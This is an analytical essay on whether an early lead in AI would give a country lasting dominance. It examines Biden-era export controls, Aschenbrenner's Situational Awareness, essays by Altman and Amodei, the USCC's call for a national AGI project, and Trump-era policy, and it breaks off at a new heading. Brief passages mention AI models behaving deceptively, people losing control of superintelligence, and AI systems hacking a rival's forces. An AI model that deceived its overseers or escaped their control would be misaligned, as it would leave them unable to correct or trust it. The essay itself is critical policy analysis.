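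Biden gave several reasons why leadership helps. It makes military and intelligence applications possible, raises economic growth, reduces the chance of an unpleasant surprise, and lets like-minded countries act together against accidents, misuse and "digital authoritarianism". His argument combines the economic and military forms of the claim and adds that the leader can influence how everyone else uses the technology. As evidence that new technology had given American forces a "decisive edge" before, he cited radar, satellite navigation and nuclear propulsion. These examples are a little awkward for a claim about lasting leads, since Britain and Germany also had radar in the Second World War and other navies now have nuclear submarines.

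The memorandum does not, however, depend on a lasting lead. Biden wrote that the United States had a head start, but that competitors were working hard to catch up and might soon spend more on research than American developers could. Sullivan, presenting the memorandum the same day, told officers at the National Defense University that the lead was "not guaranteed". The NSCAI had asserted that an early lead in AI grows, whereas Biden and Sullivan treated it as something that shrinks without constant effort. Their view gives the government more reason to spend money on AI, but less reason to expect that an early lead will settle who dominates.

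By now officials were measuring the lead by AI models as well as chips. In *Statement from National Economic Advisor Lael Brainard on National Security Memorandum* (2024), Brainard, Biden's chief economic adviser, wrote that keeping the lead in the most advanced models would be vital to national security in the coming years. Sullivan put more weight on using the models. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2024), he said that the country with the best models could still "lose because we didn't put it on the field". Sullivan, who had asked for the largest possible lead in chips, was accepting the main objection to treating a lead in models as decisive. He saw no contradiction, and there need not be one, because a government can worry about both inventing and adopting AI.

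### The diffusion rule

In the same speech, Sullivan previewed a rule on how AI should spread abroad, which the Commerce Department issued on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) describes a system that covered most of the world, with exemptions for close allies, quotas for many other countries, and continued refusal of exports to China and others under American arms embargoes.

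The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computers can run the model. The restriction applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ calculations, except those whose developers had published the weights and closed models weaker than the best model with published weights.

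Sullivan said the limits on data centres were meant to ensure that the infrastructure for training the most advanced models stayed in the United States and closely allied countries. A company from an approved country could get a single authorisation to build data centres around the world, but it had to keep at least 75 per cent of its advanced chips in the United States and certain allied countries. It could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country, so it would need at least four such countries to place the remaining 25 per cent. American companies also had to keep half their chips in the United States.

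The bureau's main stated reason was the fear that better models would help malicious people develop chemical or biological weapons, attack computer networks and carry out mass surveillance. That reason belongs to none of the three forms, and would hold even if no countries were competing.

In his October speech, Sullivan gave a second, economic reason. China was building digital infrastructure for other countries, and he wanted to offer them something better before they went down a road from which it could be "expensive and difficult to return". A lead can last this way because a country that has built its services on one supplier's chips and software must spend money and time to switch, so early sales bring later ones. Unlike the NSCAI's sentence about first-mover advantages, this can be checked by measuring what customers pay to switch. But the advantage goes to whichever country sells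 first, and quotas on sales of American chips could push some buyers towards the Chinese suppliers Sullivan was worried about.

Someone who held the AGI form of the claim would also want to keep the largest training centres at home, but so would someone who feared only theft or misuse. The rule's design therefore does not show which belief produced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the Trump administration told officials not to enforce the rule and said it would withdraw it.

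### What officials believed about AGI

Amadori and colleagues call the AGI form of the claim the "dominance doctrine". They add a military step to the intelligence explosion, in which the leader's AI develops weapons and defences that can neutralise the leader's opponents with little loss to the leader. Sullivan, Biden and the bureau cited neither step when they gave their reasons. This is weak evidence of what they privately believed, because the bureau has to justify its controls on grounds of national security or foreign policy, and a forecast about superintelligence would be much harder to defend than a list of weapons programmes.

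The most direct claim that such beliefs mattered comes from Transformer, which reported that fears about AGI, and the idea that the first country to reach it would gain irreversible dominance, partly drove the restrictions on China. It quoted no official saying so. Its account of the 2022 controls relied on a Wired investigation, which traced the key work to people who had overlapped at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, and the White House science office. They included Jason Matheny, the former NSCAI commissioner, and two White House advisers, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan. Matheny had earlier researched existential risk at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Nick Bostrom directed.

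These careers are on the record, but the claim that the three men designed the controls to win a race to AGI is an inference. It is reasonable to consider, since someone who has worked on existential risk has probably thought about superintelligence. However, CSET also studied what the PLA was buying, and the military explanation rests on that kind of research. A few advisers also could not decide alone. The diffusion rule, at least, came out of a "broad interagency process", according to Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

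By Transformer's own account, the idea that AGI would arrive suddenly and decisively took hold among key officials after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The first controls came a month earlier, so the idea cannot explain them, though it may have influenced the memorandum and the diffusion rule. Transformer also lists model weights among the items restricted in 2022, but those controls came only in January 2025. That weakens the case for an AGI motive in 2022, because restricting the most powerful models would have been better evidence of one than restricting chips.

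An Axios report from January 2025, quoted by Transformer, gives stronger evidence of how much officials thought about China. It said that China came up whenever its reporters spoke privately with Biden's senior team, and that every decision was meant to stop China "beating us to the AI punch". This is the reporters' own summary of talks with unnamed people. It supports the view that officials saw a race, but doesn't show whether they thought the prize was AGI, better weapons or market share.

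Speaking on the record in October 2024, Sullivan described a range of expert opinion on AI without saying which view he believed. Some people he had met expected AI capabilities to grow exponentially, "building on themselves", well within the decade. Others expected progress to slow, so that applying existing systems would matter most. He said his job was to prepare for the whole range.

An official in that position can act on the AGI form of the claim without believing it. Suppose export controls do the United States 5 units of harm, through lost sales and quarrels with allies, and bring 3 units of benefit if AI progress slows or 100 if it runs away. With a 10 per cent chance of runaway progress, the expected benefit is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 100 = 12.7, and it exceeds the harm at any chance above about 2 per cent. If keeping chips from Chinese weapons programmes brings 6 units of benefit by itself,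 the controls are worthwhile even if that chance is zero. An official concerned about runaway progress and one concerned only about weapons would therefore sign the same rule, so it is hard to tell from the rules what officials believed.

Buchanan, who had been Biden's special adviser on AI, went further after leaving the White House. In March 2025 he told Ezra Klein on Klein's New York Times podcast that he expected systems that would fit the term AGI within a few years, though he did not much like the term. He thought they would have profound economic, military and intelligence consequences, and that American security required the country to keep leading. This is good evidence that at least one senior adviser took AGI seriously and linked it to national power. But it is a recollection from 2025, and someone can believe that a lead in AGI matters a great deal without believing that nobody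 could ever reverse it.

Sullivan has since explained part of the change in an essay for *Foreign Affairs*. He wrote that American policy had long assumed that China was running the same race a few steps behind, and that the American lead was "durable, perhaps even self-sustaining". If that had been true, staying a couple of generations ahead would have been enough. He also wrote that Washington needs "a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China, which the aim of keeping the largest possible lead had not provided.

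## What did the 2024 essays on AGI add?

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a reason why an early lead in AI would grow. The NSCAI had only asserted this in 2021, and Jake Sullivan had asked for the largest possible lead without saying what it would achieve. *Situational Awareness* (Aschenbrenner, 2024), an essay of about 165 pages, argued that AI would soon do its own research, that the first country to reach this point would make decades of technological progress in a few years, and that its rivals' armed forces would then be obsolete. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, published an essay in July, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published one in October. Altman appealed mainly to democratic values, while Amodei combined that appeal with a milder version of Aschenbrenner's argument.

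Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. According to a course page at Aalborg University, OpenAI fired him in April 2024 after he raised concerns about its security. His essay reached political readers within weeks. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarized it in a numbered list that included his claim that superintelligence would be America's "most important national defense project".

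### From schoolchild to researcher

Aschenbrenner began with a forecast, in a chapter called *From GPT-4 to AGI*. He compared OpenAI's GPT-2, from 2019, to a preschooler and GPT-4, from 2023, to a clever high-school pupil. He estimated that "effective compute", the computing power used to train a model multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, had grown between 30,000 and a million times over those four years. He expected it to grow another 100,000 times by the end of 2027, which would take models from the level of a clever pupil to that of an expert.

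He also expected developers to remove obvious handicaps from their models, a process he called "unhobbling". Models in 2024 mostly answered without working through the problem first, and they could not use a computer as a person does. He estimated that people think at about 100 tokens a minute (a token is a word or part of one). By that measure, a model that could think usefully for only a few hundred tokens was like a worker with a few minutes for each problem, and one that could do so for millions of tokens would be like a worker with months.

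The trends he cited fall short of his total. He put the growth of computing power and of algorithmic efficiency at about threefold a year each, or tenfold together. That makes 10,000-fold over four years, and he reached 100,000-fold by supposing that someone would build a cluster of computers costing over $100 billion. The gap hardly matters to his argument, since his own range ran from 1,000 to a million. The school comparison matters more, because effective compute measures what goes into a model, and there is no scale for how much more of it a model needs to get from a bright pupil's level to a working scientist's.

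Aschenbrenner had evidence that sceptics had underestimated the pace of progress. When researchers released MATH, a set of high-school competition problems, in 2021, the best models solved about 5 per cent of them, and experts predicted little progress. Models reached 50 per cent within a year and over 90 per cent by 2024. He also acknowledged that his forecast was uncertain. Developers were running out of internet text to train on, and he saw "a very real chance things stall out".

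### A decade in a year

Aschenbrenner used "AGI" to mean a system that could do the whole job of an AI researcher. In *From AGI to Superintelligence* he calculated that the chips in use by 2027 could run the equivalent of 100 million such researchers, compared with the few hundred at a leading laboratory in 2024. He expected them to soon think faster than people too, which would raise research effort about a millionfold. He assumed this would make progress only ten times faster, which would still fit a decade's improvement in algorithms, another 100,000-fold gain, into a year or less.

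Aschenbrenner took seriously the objection that researchers need computers for their experiments as well as ideas, so 100 million automated researchers might have to wait for computing time. His friend James Bradbury put this most sharply by asking why tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to the best models, if more researchers would speed up progress so much. Bradbury's answer was that they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replied that many academics worked on other kinds of AI and did not know what the laboratories knew. He also thought automated researchers would waste far less computing power. Laboratory staff had told him that they could use three to ten times less on most projects if they avoided bugs and ran only the most useful experiments.

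Ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which is what Bostrom meant by rising recalcitrance. Aschenbrenner estimated that algorithms had become 100 times more efficient in four years while research staff at a leading laboratory had grown perhaps tenfold. If staff were the only input, the next hundredfold gain would come faster, because it would need only ten times as many researchers and the last one would let a company run 100 times as many automated ones.

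But on his own trend, computing power had also grown a hundredfold over those four years. Suppose, for illustration, that staff and computing power matter equally, so that efficiency grows as (staff × computing power)^*a*. Then 100 = (10 × 100)^*a*, and *a* is two-thirds. If the number of chips stays fixed, 100 times as many automated researchers then raise efficiency by only 100^(2/3), or about 22 times. The next round raises it about 8 times, and the explosion fades as the gains keep shrinking.

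Aschenbrenner had two replies to this kind of objection. First, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so researchers can run more experiments on the same chips. Second, one large jump may be enough, even if no chain reaction follows. By the formula above, a million times more research effort would make algorithms 10,000 times more efficient before the effect wore off. That is a tenth of the gain he forecast but still enormous, if the formula holds so far beyond past experience. These replies are the best-argued part of the essay. He thought an overnight explosion implausible, and allowed for a slower path on which AI would speed up research 1.5 to 2 times in 2026 or 2027, at least threefold a year later, and tenfold or more in 2028 or 2029.

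### How months became decisive

He expected a century of scientific progress in less than a decade once billions of superintelligent systems were working on every science. The economy might grow by 30 per cent a year or more. He answered the objection that software cannot do physical work by arguing that robots were held back mainly by their algorithms, which AI researchers could improve, so physical work would cause a few years' delay at most. He based the pace of everything else on the number of researchers. He admitted that nobody knew "the many frictions that could slow things down", so the speed of this step is largely an assumption.

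In *The Free World Must Prevail*, Aschenbrenner used the Gulf War of 1991 as his main example of what a technological lead can do in war. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and time to dig in, yet by his count the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He put the gap in military technology at 20 to 30 years. If AI compresses a century of progress into a decade, a lead of two or three years would create a gap that wide. Technology alone probably does not explain the victory, as Stephen Biddle had argued.

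The same arithmetic does not show that a lead of months would be decisive. Three months at that pace would bring two and a half years of ordinary progress, and armies have often fought with equipment that far behind their enemy's. For a short lead, Aschenbrenner suggested that the first superintelligent systems might be so good at hacking that they could shut down a rival's forces before anyone built a new weapon. He introduced this with "perhaps" and gave no evidence for it, but when he rejected arms control, he relied on the idea that being months behind could mean being behind for good.

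He also thought it likely that the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear weapons without facing serious retaliation. He argued that better sensors would find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of mouse-sized drones would sabotage them, and robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for each missile. He conceded in a note that rivals would have a strong incentive to attack the leader's data centres before it got too far ahead, but he did not consider what they would do to hide or protect their weapons. James Fearon's objection starts from that omission.

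### Chips, power and stolen secrets

Aschenbrenner thought the United States was ahead but would lose its lead by default. China could already make chips at 7 nanometres, the generation of Nvidia's A100. He estimated that Huawei's version delivered a half to a third of the performance per dollar of an equivalent Nvidia chip, but did not think this would stop a government willing to spend more. He expected electricity to matter more than chips for the largest clusters. A trillion-dollar cluster would need 100 gigawatts by his estimate, and China had added roughly as much generating capacity in a decade as the United States had in total. He proposed that the United States meet the demand with natural gas, according to the *Summary of Situational Awareness The Decade Ahead*.

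America's advantage lay in algorithms, and Aschenbrenner thought it might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger. But he believed Chinese spies could easily steal them. Unless the laboratories tightened security at once, he wrote, they would leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months. He also warned that a spy who copied the weights of an automated researcher would give China its own intelligence explosion. He rejected the argument that stolen algorithms would be useless without practical know-how, saying that Chinese engineers already knew how to train large models and that someone could explain the rest in an hour's call.

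If so, a lead made up of secrets is worth little until somebody can keep them. His case for a decisive lead therefore depends on a level of security that, by his own account, did not exist. He recognized this and treated security as the most urgent task.

Aschenbrenner assumed that China would race. He wrote of what Beijing would do "if and when" it woke up to AGI, and said that Americans should plan for an all-out Chinese effort, though he admitted that he did not know the Chinese leadership's intentions. He feared what any dictator could do with superintelligence, because robot police and soldiers would never mutiny and near-perfect lie detectors would find every dissenter. Past dictatorships had all ended, but he thought one with superintelligence might not. He said that he preferred democracies because they can correct their mistakes, not because he was sure their values were right.

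Aschenbrenner also wanted a wide lead for safety. He argued that a country two years ahead could pause for six months during an intelligence explosion to check that its systems were under control, but a country only two months ahead would not dare. An international treaty seemed "fanciful" to him. In his view, the arms control of the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain anything by secretly building a few more. A country that secretly started an intelligence explosion, however, could gain a decisive advantage. He wanted the United States to establish a clear lead first, then offer to share the peaceful benefits of AI with China and promise not to interfere in its affairs.

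### The Project

Aschenbrenner predicted that the American government would take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. In *The Project* he imagined the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily, Congress providing trillions of dollars, and a few hundred researchers moving to a secure site. He expected a joint venture between companies and government, more like the Pentagon's dealings with Boeing than outright nationalisation.

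His evidence was that Washington tends to act late and then all at once. In March 2020 it went from complacency about Covid to spending more than a tenth of national output within weeks. Work on the atomic bomb also began slowly. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt in 1939, and the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for $6,000 in research funding. In 1941 an American committee ignored a British finding that a bomb was feasible, and the full effort began only that December. Both cases show that the government can move quickly after a shock, but not whether AI would cause a shock that everyone interpreted the same way.

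Aschenbrenner insisted that his main claim was a prediction, but he also called the Project "the only sane" option. He argued that no private company could keep out a determined foreign intelligence service, and that commercial rivals would struggle to slow down together for safety. He also argued that a chief executive who controlled superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government, so soldiers and courts with a long record of restraint should hold the power. These reasons fill a gap in Bostrom's argument, which never required the winner to be a country. Under the Project, the first company to build superintelligence would in effect belong to the state. Aschenbrenner was not sure the government would be competent, and he said hardly anyone had thought about how to organise the Project.

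### Altman and Amodei

Altman published "Who will control the future of AI?" in the *Washington Post* on 25 July 2024. He wrote that the world faced a choice between a democratic and an authoritarian vision of AI. He warned that if authoritarian governments took the lead, they would force companies to hand over their users' data, find new ways to spy on their citizens and build cyberweapons. He wanted a coalition led by the United States, better security at AI companies, far more data centres and power plants, clear rules on exports, and new international bodies to set norms.

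As evidence of the stakes, Altman cited China's aim to lead the world in AI by 2030 and a warning from Putin. In Altman's version, Putin said the country that wins the AI race would become the ruler of the world. Altman left out Putin's remark about monopoly. This part of the essay repeats earlier claims. The rest describes what a bad government could do with good AI, and most of that also applies to a government in second place. Altman did not explain why a lead would last.

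Amodei's essay, "Machines of Loving Grace", appeared in October 2024 and is mostly about medicine, poverty and work. He described "powerful AI" as a country of geniuses in a data centre, thought it could come as early as 2026, and expected it to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten years. He was more cautious than Aschenbrenner about speed, because experiments on cells take time and institutions resist change. He also saw no reason to think AI by itself would favour democracy.

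For that reason he proposed an "entente strategy", a name he credited to a forthcoming RAND paper. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, build quickly and deny chips and chipmaking machines to its adversaries. It would use the resulting lead to gain military superiority and offer a share of AI's benefits to any country that supported it. Eventually, even its worst opponents would be better off accepting the offer than competing. Amodei hoped this might bring about an "eternal 1991", referring to the collapse of the Soviet Union that year. Aschenbrenner also referred to 1991, but for the Gulf War.

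| | Aschenbrenner | Altman | Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the leader gains | Complete military dominance | Influence over how the world uses AI | Military superiority and a strong bargaining position |
| Why the lead lasts | AI improves AI | No reason given | Rivals accept a bargain |
| Part played by democratic values | The reason to fear a Chinese victory | Most of the case | The purpose of the strategy |

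In Amodei's essay, a temporary lead is enough because the bargain makes the advantage last. This mechanism differs from an intelligence explosion, and its weakness is that the other side has to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the bargain brings China a gain of 5 and the coalition a gain of 15. On the formula for relative gains, China values it at 5 − *k* × 10 and refuses if *k* is above one half. A government that has just heard its rivals announce a plan for military superiority is likely to care at least that much about the gap.

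Three months later, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model, Amodei moved closer to the AGI form of the claim. In an essay on export controls, he wrote that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage" because AI systems can eventually help make smarter ones, though he did not claim that this was certain.

In each essay, democratic values are a reason to prefer one winner over another, if there is going to be a winner. They do not show that a lead is decisive, even if they seem to. A reader who shares all three men's politics can still doubt that anyone will win in the sense they mean.

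### Replies

The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, answered Amodei within days in "The Hopium Wars". He thought the entente was a delusion because nobody knew how to control the AI that the democracies would be racing to build, so whoever built it first would lose along with everyone else. He suggested that China and the United States each set strict safety standards out of self-interest, since neither government wants its companies to build something it cannot control. The two countries would compete instead over AI tools that stay under human control. This plan would need much less trust than a treaty, but it would work only if both governments were persuaded of the danger.

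Aschenbrenner closed his essay by calling his outlook "AGI realism", and critics took up the name. Some of them object that technology alone seldom decides wars. Most wars are limited, meaning a government commits only as much as it thinks the aim is worth, and the United States left Afghanistan in 2021 with every technical advantage intact. The obvious reply is that superintelligence might let a country win with so little sacrifice that political will no longer matters. That may be right, but it assumes an advantage that large, which is the point in dispute. The reply also has little bearing on a war between the United States and China, which the two sides might be unable to keep limited.

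Other critics dispute that the Project is inevitable. They argue that a technology becomes a matter of national security partly because influential people describe it as one, and that those people could instead warn about specific dangers, such as AI helping someone make biological weapons. Aschenbrenner's prediction is more likely to come true if officials believe it. Critics also expect other states, including some that the entente would need as members, to unite against a country that openly seeks dominance.

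In "The Most Dangerous Fiction" (2025), Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh challenged the assumption that China was racing to build AGI. He feared that Americans who acted on it might start the race themselves and spoil the chance of cooperating on safety. Aschenbrenner's essay contains a partial answer. He expected Beijing to start racing once AI's profits and capabilities became obvious, whatever Americans said, and did not claim it was already doing so in 2024. The two therefore disagree less about whether China was racing in 2024 than about what would make it start. China's official language has become more ambitious since then, with Xi's talk of "superiority" in 2025, but this came after both the American chip controls and the essays, so it fits either account.

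Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have since drafted the kind of treaty that Aschenbrenner dismissed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that states halt the advance of dangerous AI and keep today's safe applications. The main problem, as Aschenbrenner said, is secret cheating. A cluster that draws as much power as he predicted would be very hard to hide. But if algorithms keep improving at the rate he described, a cheat would need a smaller cluster every year.

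Amodei's "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026) gave a fuller reply to calls for a slowdown. He thought a general halt was unrealistic, but that withholding chips from autocracies could delay them for a few years, giving democracies time to build AI more carefully. Aschenbrenner had made the same argument, that a lead provides a margin of safety. It depends on the leaders slowing down when they are ahead, and competition among American companies discourages that.

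### The forecasts so far

Aschenbrenner attached dates to many of his predictions. Several fall in 2027 or later, so by October 2026 it was too early to judge them.

| Forecast | When he expected it | By October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models match experts on GPQA, a test of PhD-level science | Within a generation or two | OpenAI reported this for its o1 model in September 2024 |
| Models work on a problem at length before answering | By 2027 | o1 was the first widely used example |
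| AI engineers with blind spots speed up research 1.5 to 2 times | 2026 or 2027 | Coding agents are central to AI engineering; the speed-up is hard to measure |
| AI does the whole job of an AI researcher | By the end of 2027 | Not yet |
| Key secrets leak to China | Between June 2025 and June 2026 | No public proof |
| A government-led Project | 2027 or 2028 | No merger of the laboratories |

He predicted the technology well. Models that think for longer arrived three months after his essay. Rendall and colleagues say the early stages of AI improving AI are arguably already visible, because coding agents play such a large role in building new systems. They also note that many people now expect AGI within a decade, and that a few think it has arrived. This supports the first step of his argument and the beginning of the second. Nothing has yet tested his claims about a decade of progress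 in a year, or about armies.

Aschenbrenner may have been too bold about electricity. He wrote of 100 gigawatts for one cluster, while according to CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, the data centres that companies were planning or building across many sites could together add more than 80 gigawatts of capacity in the United States by 2030. Investment is closer to the scale he described. He noted that the Manhattan and Apollo projects each cost 0.4 per cent of national output at their peak, or about $100 billion a year today. The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* put the yearly investment promised to Stargate, a data-centre venture led by OpenAI, at roughly that sum, though Stargate's money comes from companies rather than the government.

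The forecast about spies is the hardest to check, because a successful theft would probably stay secret. China's models have come much closer to America's since 2024, as he warned they could. But Chinese laboratories have published important methods of their own, so their progress is poor evidence of theft.

*Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a scorecard on a personal blog that covers events up to May 2026, finds that his predictions about computing and energy have held up better than his predictions about political coalitions. He wanted Washington to keep the largest clusters out of dictatorships and to treat chips and laboratories as military secrets. Instead, Washington loosened export controls, and companies made deals to build data centres in the Persian Gulf. The scorecard also counts research on deceptive behaviour in AI models as evidence against his confidence that people would learn to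 control superintelligence, and his whole case for a national victory depends on that control.

By September 2024 Aschenbrenner had founded an investment firm focused on AGI, as he said on a Stanford Digital Economy Lab event page (2024). Its assets were over $1.5 billion, according to the Aalborg course page. He therefore gains if investors come to share his expectations, which is a reason to check his numbers. The fund may also be a sign that he believes what he wrote. Its profits would be evidence about the demand for chips and power, but not about whether AI could find every submarine.

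He thought officials would start asking in about 2026 or 2027 whether the country needed a Manhattan Project for AGI. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended one to Congress in November 2024, five months after his essay appeared.

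## How did a national AGI project become an official recommendation, and what followed?

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) advised Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The commissioners supported this recommendation with almost no analysis of AGI, and the government has not set up such a programme. In 2025 the Trump administration made "global dominance" in AI its aim, but some of the officials in charge expected to achieve it by selling American technology to the world. By late 2026 Trump was still promising to win the AI race, but he had also agreed to talks with China about AI's dangers.

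### The USCC's recommendation

The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) listed ten of its 32 recommendations as especially important and put a national AGI project first. All 12 commissioners voted for the report, but they voted on it as a whole, so the vote doesn't show how strongly each of them supported the project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken says the idea came from him. He proposed it within months of Leopold Aschenbrenner's prediction that the government would take charge of AGI, though he didn't mention Aschenbrenner when he defended the project to Axios (2025).

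The commissioners wanted Congress to let the government sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give the project a "DX rating", the highest priority in military purchasing, which obliges suppliers to fill its orders first. They gave no cost or date, and didn't say how anyone would keep the resulting system under control. Their definition of AGI is also confused. They defined it as systems "as good as or better than" humans that would also surpass the sharpest human minds at every task, which a system only as good as humans would not do.

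AGI appears in the nearly 800-page report only where the commissioners recommend racing to build it. The supporting chapter, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens with the broader claim that whichever country leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will tip the balance of power and reap economic benefits far into the century. The commissioners did not show that AGI has first-mover advantages, so their claim is an assertion when applied to AGI, much like the NSCAI's in 2021.

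They had better evidence that the United States was ahead in advanced chips, total computing power and models. One estimate put Chinese firms about five years behind in mass-producing the best logic chips, and Alibaba's chairman thought Chinese companies were at least two years behind in AI. These facts don't show that China was racing to AGI, and they are a slightly odd basis for an emergency programme, though a country that is ahead may also want to protect its position.

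The chapter's evidence on whether a lead lasts is mixed. The best example of a lasting lead is CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on Nvidia's chips. As more of these chips are used, more programmers learn CUDA, and they then want more Nvidia chips. About four million developers used it. But Huawei overcame a similar dependence. After Washington cut it off from licensed Android software in 2019, Huawei developed its own operating system, which was on more than 900 million devices by 2024. State support and a protected home market helped. Huawei is now trying to replace CUDA as well, although Chinese programmers complain that its version is full of bugs.

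The commissioners also worried that American models with published weights were helping Chinese firms catch up, which suggests that a lead in models is hard to keep. They mentioned that China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, but did not consider what that test, or the earlier, short American monopoly on the bomb, implies for a new Manhattan Project.

The chapter draws partly on a hearing on 1 February 2024, recorded in the USCC's *Current and Emerging Technologies in U.S.-China Economic and National Security Competition* (2024). Ngor Luong of CSET testified there about investment in Chinese AI, the institutions behind it and how Beijing governs it. The commissioners quote her research with two colleagues, which found that most of China's state-backed investment funds fall short of their ambitions. This is useful evidence about Chinese industrial policy and makes China sound less formidable,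 but it has no bearing on whether the first country to build AGI would dominate.

The chapter's missing argument is a more serious fault than the mistakes some critics seized on, such as references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed, and to OpenAI as "a closed model". Those mistakes suggest that nobody with technical knowledge checked the text, but they don't show that the chapter is wrong to say AGI would change the balance of power.

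### How the commissioners defended it

Commissioner Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but the report did not establish this. He also said that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change "can often" shift the balance of power. That is a reasonable reading of history, but the recommendation depends on a much stronger claim.

Kuiken and the vice-chair, Randall Schriver, answered harder questions from Axios in February 2025. Kuiken said it was critical for the United States to be the "first mover" but did not say why being second would be bad. Asked whether people might lose control of AGI, he replied that he would rather the American government had it than the Chinese government. His answer is a reason to prefer an American winner if somebody can control the system. He conceded that there were risks "along the way" that the country would have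 to confront. Schriver was more worried about complacency than about a lack of regulation.

Kuiken's main argument was that Americans should assume China could surprise them at any time, and shouldn't wait for the intelligence agencies to report that it was further ahead than they had thought. Suppose an official thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that China has a secret AGI project, and a 60 per cent chance that American spies would find one if it existed. If they find nothing, the official's estimate should fall to 0.3 × 0.4 ÷ (0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7), or about 15 per cent. If the spies would have only a 10 per cent chance of finding it, the estimate should fall only to 28 per cent. Kuiken's advice makes sense in the second case. Intelligence agencies might well miss a new algorithm, but a project on the scale he wanted for the United States would need huge numbers of chips and a lot of electricity,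 which are much harder to hide.

### DeepSeek and the AI Action Plan

The surprise Kuiken had warned of seemed to arrive in January 2025. On the 20th DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model similar to the o1 model OpenAI had released four months earlier, and published its weights. DeepSeek had estimated that the final training run of the model R1 was built on cost about $5.6 million, based on 2.8 million hours of chip time at $2 an hour. Investors were alarmed, even though the figure excluded earlier experiments and the cost of owning the chips. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, and Trump called DeepSeek a wake-up call for American industry.

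People who wanted a race treated DeepSeek as proof that China was close. It was also evidence that a lead in AI can be short. A four-month gap would matter only if AI could improve itself enormously within four months, and nothing about R1 showed that it could. R1 also didn't show that export controls were useless, because DeepSeek had trained on Nvidia chips that were designed to comply with the 2022 limits and that Washington didn't restrict until October 2023. Schriver told Axios that the timing was "really quite helpful" as the administration considered tighter controls.

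On 23 January 2025, four days before Nvidia's fall, Trump had already signed an order making it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". The order also required his advisers to write a plan, and they published the AI Action Plan on 23 July. It opens with a statement by Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

They justified seeking dominance with the claim about the largest AI ecosystem, and explained its economic half in their export proposals. They argued that America should sell its whole "stack" of chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join its side, because customers it failed to supply would turn to its rivals. This economic argument is fairly good, and rests on the same switching costs that Jake Sullivan had pointed to in 2024. They gave no comparable explanation of how a large ecosystem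 brings military superiority. They compared the contest to the space race, but winning that race did not give the United States control over the Soviet Union.

They did not adopt the USCC's proposal. They left AI development to private companies, with the government removing regulations and helping with power and data centres.

### Two ideas of winning

David Sacks, who co-wrote the plan and was then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued in August 2025, after OpenAI released GPT-5, that events had disproved the theory of a rapid takeoff, because the leading models were performing at similar levels and none was pulling away. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser on AI, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction and harmful". For both men, winning meant that the world would run on American technology. Krishnan suggested measuring this by market share, for example how much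 of the world's AI output comes from American models on American chips.

The Energy Department had used grander language in May 2025, calling AI "the next Manhattan Project". The difference matters most for the sale of chips.

| | If the prize is AGI | If the prize is market share |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of winning | An American system can do AI research by itself | Other countries use American chips and models |
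| Advanced chips for China | Withhold them | Sell some, to keep Chinese developers on American technology |
| Models with published weights | They help rivals catch up | They attract users abroad |
| Cost of coming second | Possibly permanent defeat | Lower sales and less say over standards |

Trump mostly followed the second column. His administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself that summer. In December he agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking a quarter of the revenue. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology.

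Whether that works depends on the cost of switching. Suppose a company pays $100 million a year for American chips and software, a Chinese supplier offers something as good for $80 million, and switching would cost a one-time $50 million. Switching would save only $40 million over two years, so the company would stay, but $60 million over three, so it would leave. Companies therefore keep buying American when the price difference is small or they plan only a year or two ahead. Beijing plans further ahead and has a political reason to switch, as Huawei's operating system showed.

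Sacks's argument about the models had some merit, since a model pulling away from all the others would have been the first sign of a decisive lead. But similar performance among models can't rule out an intelligence explosion while people still do most of the work of improving AI. His evidence also dates from the summer of 2025. In September 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that AI systems across the industry were starting to improve their successors. If he is right, the theory Sacks dismissed will soon be properly tested.

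### The Genesis Mission

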